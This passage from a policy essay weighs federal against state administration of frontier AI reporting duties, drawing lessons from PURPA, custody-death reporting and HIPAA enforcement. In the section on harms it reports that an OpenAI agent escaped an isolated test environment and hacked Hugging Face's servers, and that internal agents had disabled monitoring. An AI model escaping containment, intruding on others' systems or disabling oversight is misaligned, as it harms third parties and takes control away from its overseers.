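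GAO checked the results for the 2021 fiscal year by comparing the states' reports with public sources. In *Deaths in Custody* (2022), it identified 990 deaths that states had potentially failed to report:

- 341 deaths in prisons, which the states had disclosed on their own websites
- 649 deaths during arrests, which appeared in a public national database

Also, 70% of the records that states did submit lacked at least one legally required piece of information. The count of 990 probably misses some deaths, because GAO could find only those that someone else had already made public, but it may also include some that did not meet the legal definition of a death in custody.

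Weak federal checking explains the omission of the 341 prison deaths better than secrecy does, because the states had published them. The Justice Department could have made the same comparison, but it had not yet established whether each state was complying and had not used the 10% penalty. It had also taken about five years to start collecting data under the Act.

Deciding whether to impose the penalty is difficult because the cut may not affect the agency that failed to report. A state with a $5 million grant could lose up to $500,000, and the cut might fall on police training or victims' services while the sheriff who failed to report a death lost nothing. The state office that administers the grant often has no direct authority over local jails and police departments. Some states may have lacked the staff or legal power to get the information, and GAO's count alone doesn't distinguish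 them from states that were reluctant to report.

Deaths during arrest were also harder to define than deaths in prison, where it is clear who is in custody. A police department has to decide whether a man who collapsed during a chase, or shot himself as officers approached, was in custody.

Earlier federal collections suggest that it also matters whether reports come directly or through an intermediary. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, used to ask prisons and jails directly about deaths in custody, and nearly all of them answered. For deaths during arrests it relied on coordinators in each state, and a study it commissioned found that the programme had counted at most 49% of killings by police in the years examined. Deaths in prison are easier to count, so the use of coordinators does not explain the whole difference. Still, the Act replaced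 a direct system that worked well for prisons and jails with an indirect one, and added a penalty that the department did not use.

### Enforcement by state attorneys general: health privacy

In the fourth form, a federal agency writes the rules and collects the reports, and states can sue companies that break the rules. Health privacy law has worked this way since 2009. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits how hospitals, insurers and their contractors may use patients' information. The federal Department of Health and Human Services writes the detailed rules, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them.

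The HITECH Act of 2009 lets a state attorney general sue over HIPAA violations in federal court on behalf of the state's residents. The state normally has to notify the Department of Health and Human Services first, and the department can join the case. A state cannot sue over a violation while a federal action about it is pending. The opt-in for attorneys general in the July FRONTIER Act works in much the same way. This form does not commandeer the states, because no state has to sue.

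Connecticut brought the first case in January 2010 against the insurer Health Net, which had lost a hard drive containing the records of about 446,000 people in the state. Health Net settled that July for $250,000. Vermont, Minnesota and Massachusetts also brought early cases. In 2018 twelve states filed the first joint lawsuit, against the Indiana company Medical Informatics Engineering, after hackers took the records of about 3.9 million people. The company settled with sixteen states the following year for $900,000, or about 23 cents per person affected.

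The amounts are small partly because Congress capped them. A state can recover up to $100 per violation, but no more than $25,000 per calendar year for violations of the same requirement. Without the annual cap, $100 for each person affected by a breach of 446,000 people would have come to $44.6 million. States therefore often add claims under their own consumer-protection laws, which can be worth more than the federal claim.

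Money is a likely reason attorneys general have not used the power more. A privacy case needs technical experts and may take years, and an office that can recover only $25,000 on a federal claim has reason to assign its lawyers to other cases. Reluctance may also contribute, but it is hard to measure because attorneys general do not have to explain why they did not sue. Unclear definitions seem less important here than in the other three programmes, because the federal rules are detailed and every state enforces the same ones.

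Official reviews have covered federal enforcement more than state enforcement. In November 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the Office for Civil Rights had audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017 but checked only 8 of HIPAA's 180 requirements. None of the 8 covered physical or technical security, such as locks on server rooms or login controls, so a state attorney general could have learned little from the audits about whether a hospital's computers were secure.

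Breach reports are more useful to the states. An organisation must notify the department within 60 days of discovering a breach that affects 500 or more people, and the department publishes a list of these cases. A state attorney general with no privacy engineers can use the list to decide which companies to investigate. A company that hides a breach does not appear on it, so the states still depend on whistleblowers, journalists and federal auditors to find the worst offenders.

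## Would an AI reporting rule left to the states repeat PURPA's problems?

A reporting rule left to the states would probably repeat PURPA's weak enforcement and produce uneven results wherever officials had to judge the quality of a company's safety work. It would be less likely to repeat the disputes over avoided cost, because training compute is easier to determine. But it would add a problem PURPA mostly lacked, since much of the harm from a lax state could fall on people elsewhere.

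### How much the states would have to judge

Avoided cost depended on what a utility would have done without a small producer, while training compute is a count of operations that chips have already performed. Two states with the same counting rules and records should reach nearly the same figure.

Safety frameworks leave much more to judgement. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI disclose as much as its competitors do. Arkansas gave its utilities similar discretion in the 1980s by never defining avoided cost.

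California's officials have less discretion than a utility commission had under PURPA. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write rules on key definitions, but the final law only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This keeps a future attorney general from quietly narrowing the definitions, but it also makes them slow to fix, whereas a utility commission could change its pricing method with a single order.

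### Does leniency pay?

Under PURPA, a state could protect its own residents by offering small producers poor terms, as Idaho did with its two-year contracts.

A state might hope that a lenient AI reporting rule would attract data centres, along with construction jobs and tax revenue. The rule would probably have little effect on where data centres are built if it applied to companies instead of buildings. A developer that does business in California has the same duties under SB 53 wherever it puts its chips, so it gains nothing by moving them. Electricity prices are also likely to matter more than paperwork. A data centre that draws 150 MW all year uses about 1.3 million MWh, so a difference of $10 per MWh between two states is worth about $13 million a year.

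Inspections are different because they happen at a particular building. If State A let inspectors examine chips and logs without notice and State B did not, a developer worried about its trade secrets could build in State B. Leaving inspections to the states would therefore reward the most lenient of them.

California may have the most to gain of any state from going easy on developers. It is home to most of the world's leading AI companies, according to Lawfare. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Yet California sued OpenAI in November 2026, so a company's importance to the state's economy does not guarantee it gentle treatment.

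### Can one strict state make up for the others?

Under PURPA, a utility dealt with its own state's commission, so Connecticut's improved contracts didn't help a wind developer in Idaho. AI developers, by contrast, usually offer the same model across the country. If California makes a developer publish a safety framework, people in Idaho can read it too. Rubenstein notes that the strictest state's requirements may become the national standard in practice.

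One strict state helps the rest of the country less with incident reports, which California keeps confidential, and least with inspections, because California's inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in Texas. Relying on one state also exposes the whole country to that state's politics. If California repealed SB 53, residents of states without a similar law would depend on the laws of New York and Illinois.

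The Constitution sets some limits on a state's reach. A state normally cannot discriminate against businesses from other states, and courts may strike down a law that burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps local people. Rubenstein thinks a rule that treats all AI developers alike would not be discriminatory, but he finds it hard to predict how courts would weigh its burdens against its local benefits.

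In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in certain conditions. A duty to publish a document is probably easier to defend than that ban, because the developer can comply without changing its product.

### Who is harmed, and who notices?

When a state applied PURPA badly, most of the losses were local. Electricity customers in California and New York paid for overpriced contracts, and they could complain to their own state's officials. A dangerous AI model could harm people anywhere. If the damage were spread evenly across the country, a state with 2% of the population would suffer about 2% of it but could keep all the jobs and taxes the developer brought. Its voters would have less reason to demand a correction than California's electricity customers had in 1985.

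A developer's mistake can affect other companies. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). His office subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and he sued the company on 16 November.

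Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance under state law and that its promises about safety are deceptive. He wants a court to make the company change those practices and give up any profits from them. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office said the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. It also pointed to stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

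California went to court less than four months after the incident became public, which is good evidence that a state can act against a large developer. But OpenAI announced this incident itself, so the case is much weaker evidence that a state can act on incidents that stay hidden. A power producer that could not get a contract under PURPA knew what it had lost. If a developer leaves an incident out of its reports or understates its training compute, outsiders may not know, and nobody may be able to show a court a specific injury.

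The lawsuit also shows a weakness of voluntary disclosure, since a company that publishes less gives an attorney general less to cite. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A legal duty to report can remove the advantage of withholding such information, but only if someone can detect when a company withholds it.

Employees are often in the best position to do that, and both levels of government have left gaps in their protection. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects. Bullock found that the June draft of the Great American AI Act protected only employees who report a violation of federal law. It would not have protected an engineer who warned the government about a legal but dangerous experiment. Fixing these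 gaps might uncover more missing reports than moving the work from state offices to a federal one.

### What changes when there are only about five companies?

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five. Russo counted more than 2,000 new power producers between 1980 and 1992, and each needed a contract. A regulator with only about five companies to watch can keep a list of every document it expects and call the company when one is late. This works well for safety frameworks and quarterly summaries but not for incident reports, which have no due date until an incident happens.

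The small number of companies weakens a common argument for state control. Rubenstein argues that states can test different policies at the same time, so the country learns faster than it would under a single national rule. Russo could compare states under PURPA because each state's rules applied mainly to projects built there. If all five AI companies follow the strictest state's publication rule everywhere, researchers will have no differences between states to study.

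States could still learn from handling the reports differently. For example, New York's financial regulator and California's emergency office might receive similar incident reports, and one might be much better at spotting the serious ones. That would be evidence about how to staff an office, but not about whether the duty to report makes AI safer.

### The case for one national rule

Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued for national rules before a House subcommittee in September 2025.

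Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, argues that frontier AI affects national security and the whole economy, which the Constitution's framers meant the federal government to handle. He also thinks a state's authority should end at its borders. A lab cannot afford 50 separate training runs, so if one state changes how a company trains its model, everyone gets the changed model, and people in the other 49 states live with the choices of legislators they cannot vote out. Frazier distinguishes this from the pork case because California's ban did not force farmers to change their whole production process or the nature of their product. He would let states regulate how people use AI, including through some disclosure rules and laws against deception.

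Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, argues that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. He adds that states cannot serve as laboratories for policy when one or two large states set the rules for everyone, because a state that prefers lighter rules never gets to try them. He would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, oversee frontier models. States could still use their general laws against people and companies that cause harm with AI.

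The best objection to Frazier is that a reporting rule does not require a second training run, since a developer can send several states the same safety framework for the same model. By late 2026 only three states had enacted frontier AI laws, and those laws were similar, although Thierer cites more than 1,000 AI-related state bills as evidence of a coming patchwork. Rubenstein adds that the industry, by lobbying against federal rules, helped create the patchwork it complains about.

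Supporters of uniformity can fairly reply that a reporting rule can turn into a rule about the model itself. If a state can reject a safety framework as inadequate, the developer may have to change how it trains the model to satisfy that state. Frazier's argument is therefore a good one against letting 50 states decide separately what is safe enough, but a much weaker one against making developers send the same report to all 50.

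### The case for a continuing state role

Rubenstein and the legal scholar Alvin Hung respond to a proposal that would have stopped states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1 in July 2025.

Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, argues that federal law should support state AI rules without capping them. His main model is the Clean Air Act, under which states write plans that meet or exceed national standards. He also suggests waivers like those in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which let a state try a different approach and then review the results. As a lighter option, federal agencies could publish technical benchmarks and reward states that adopt them. His central reason is that AI changes quickly and Congress may respond slowly. States could act in the meantime, and federal agencies could learn from them.

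Rubenstein emphasises the value of having two enforcers, because if an industry gains too much influence over one level of government, the other may still bring a case. He also thinks state bills force useful arguments to be made in public. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had publicly supported government oversight of AI, but they opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. And if state laws become inconvenient enough, companies have a reason to accept compromises in Congress that they would otherwise refuse.

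Critics reply that complying with several sets of rules costs money, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Rubenstein concedes this and also accepts that states with less expertise may protect their residents less well. The cost to small companies is a weak objection to frontier reporting, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also pay for a compliance office. Unequal expertise is a more serious problem, because a poorly staffed state office may accept a vague framework without recognizing the flaw.

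PURPA also gives some reason to doubt that the federal government would learn from the states. FERC invited state experiments but took 40 years to revise its own assumption about long-term prices. Congress could partly address this concern by requiring a federal agency to review the states' results every two years.

Hung and Rubenstein's arguments are most persuasive against a federal ban on state rules that offers no replacement. They must be weaker against a bill like the July FRONTIER Act, which would have replaced state reporting duties with federal ones on the same subjects.

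### The price of preemption

Bullock agrees with much of the case for federal rules. He thinks only the federal government has the staff, experience and legal authority to run a complicated national programme. His main example is Illinois, which will require audits from 2028 but gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Because developers will choose and pay their auditors, he expects the least demanding auditors to win the business, whereas a federal agency could license auditors and set minimum standards.

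Bullock also worries about what happens without a federal law. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He argues that, whether or not the decision was wise, the government had to improvise with powers meant for other purposes, and Anthropic got no due process.

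Even so, he concluded that the June draft of the Great American AI Act would do more harm than good. He expected courts to consider a state law's effects as well as its wording when deciding whether the act preempted it. The Supreme Court did this in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, when it treated a California ban on certain meat sales as a command to slaughterhouses. A state's child-safety rule for chatbots might be preempted too if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

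Bullock was more concerned about future laws. He expected the risks of AI to become clearer between 2027 and 2029, which would let states pass laws that were politically impossible in 2026. The draft would have blocked those laws. Congress has also found it much harder than states have to pass AI laws, so a federal law that soon became inadequate might remain in place for years.

Bullock would accept a narrower trade, in which Congress replaced state rules on audits, transparency and incident reports with strong federal rules on the same three subjects. This seems better than broad preemption, which would remove child-safety and other protections for which the bill offered no replacement. Supporters of broad preemption can object that under the narrower trade, states might regulate frontier models under other headings, and companies would face a patchwork again.

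### What if the federal office is weak?

A single federal office would remove the differences between states, but it might be as reluctant to enforce the rules as FERC was. Bullock doubts that the Commerce Department would prioritise AI safety, because its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about it. He still thinks Congress should create the legal powers early, so they are ready if the government's attitude changes.

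Khan identifies a timing problem in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal that Congress preempt state frontier AI laws and have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Preemption can take effect in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop some of the evaluation methods. In the meantime, the state laws would be gone and the federal system would not yet work. CAISI also could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so CAISI would have been easier to ignore if it had fewer staff.

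Even defining what companies must report can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan wrote four years later that the government had still not settled which incidents the law covers. If Congress had preempted state reporting rules when it passed that law, companies could have had no reporting requirement in effect for four years.

If Congress preempted state law and the federal AI office then did nothing, nobody would be in charge of reporting. This risk is greater than the one FERC posed, because state commissions were still in charge when FERC did nothing under PURPA, and some of them did the job well. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the office had published its rules and begun to accept reports.

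### Five duties, judged separately

The best arrangement depends on the duty. The table compares three ways to administer each duty and shows which PURPA problem each way would avoid or repeat.

| Duty | Federal administration | State administration | Shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Avoids unequal terms; keeps the risk that one passive agency tolerates poor compliance | Keeps vague terms, though one strict state can help everyone | Federal minimum that states may exceed; avoids unequal minimum terms and reliance on one agency |
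| Reporting incidents | Avoids conflicting state definitions; may keep slow correction | Keeps conflicting definitions | One federal form, with copies to states; avoids conflicting definitions and reliance on one agency |
| Counting compute | Avoids different methods for the same quantity | Keeps different methods | Federal method, with state thresholds; avoids different methods but keeps some unequal coverage |
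| Inspecting sites | Avoids dependence on the local state; keeps the risk of a passive agency | Keeps dependence on the local state | Federal inspectors with voluntary state help; avoids dependence on the local state |
| Imposing penalties | Keeps FERC's reluctance to sue | Avoids reliance on one enforcer; keeps conflicting interpretations | Either level can sue under federal definitions; reduces both faults |

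The case for a federal rule is clearest for the method of counting compute. The country would learn very little from states using different methods, and a developer's legal duties should not depend on which method a state uses. States could still choose which models to cover, since a state that wanted to include smaller ones could set a lower threshold and use the federal method.

Federal inspectors also make more sense than state ones. A state-run system would depend on whichever state had the data centre, and that state might fear losing the next one. In The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, proposes leaving data centres' electricity and water to state agencies, which have managed both for decades, and giving the federal government the main role in national security.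 Federal inspectors could still use states' electricity records to decide which sites to visit first, although Congress might have to persuade states to share them.

For incident reports, a shared design is better than either level of government acting alone. Thierer's point about classified intelligence applies most strongly here. If someone steals a model's weights, a federal office may recognise the methods of a foreign intelligence service, while a state office would see only a theft. But if the federal office is slow or uninterested, a state with its own copy of the report can warn the public or open an investigation. Sharing reports also increases the risk of leaks, since every additional recipient has to keep them secure.

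State administration would cause the least trouble for safety frameworks, because a document published for one state is available to all. A federal minimum would still improve on SB 53 by ruling out bare frameworks like xAI's. Khan considers transparency the easiest part of OpenAI's proposal to implement, because companies have already published documents that could serve as templates. Congress or an agency would need to specify what reports must contain and how often companies must file them. Someone would also have to settle disputes over redactions. Khan suggests that companies give a regulator a confidential, unredacted copy so that the regulator can check what they left out.

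Having more than one enforcer helps most with penalties. California's case against OpenAI suggests that at least one attorney general is willing to pursue a frontier developer, whatever the Commerce Department's priorities are. One willing state may be enough, because a penalty for hiding an incident would discourage the company from hiding incidents anywhere. The federal definitions would have to be precise, or they could lead to long court disputes like those under PURPA over when a utility becomes bound to buy power. The penalties would also have to be large enough to justify a state's work on a case, unlike those that states can recover under federal health-privacy law.
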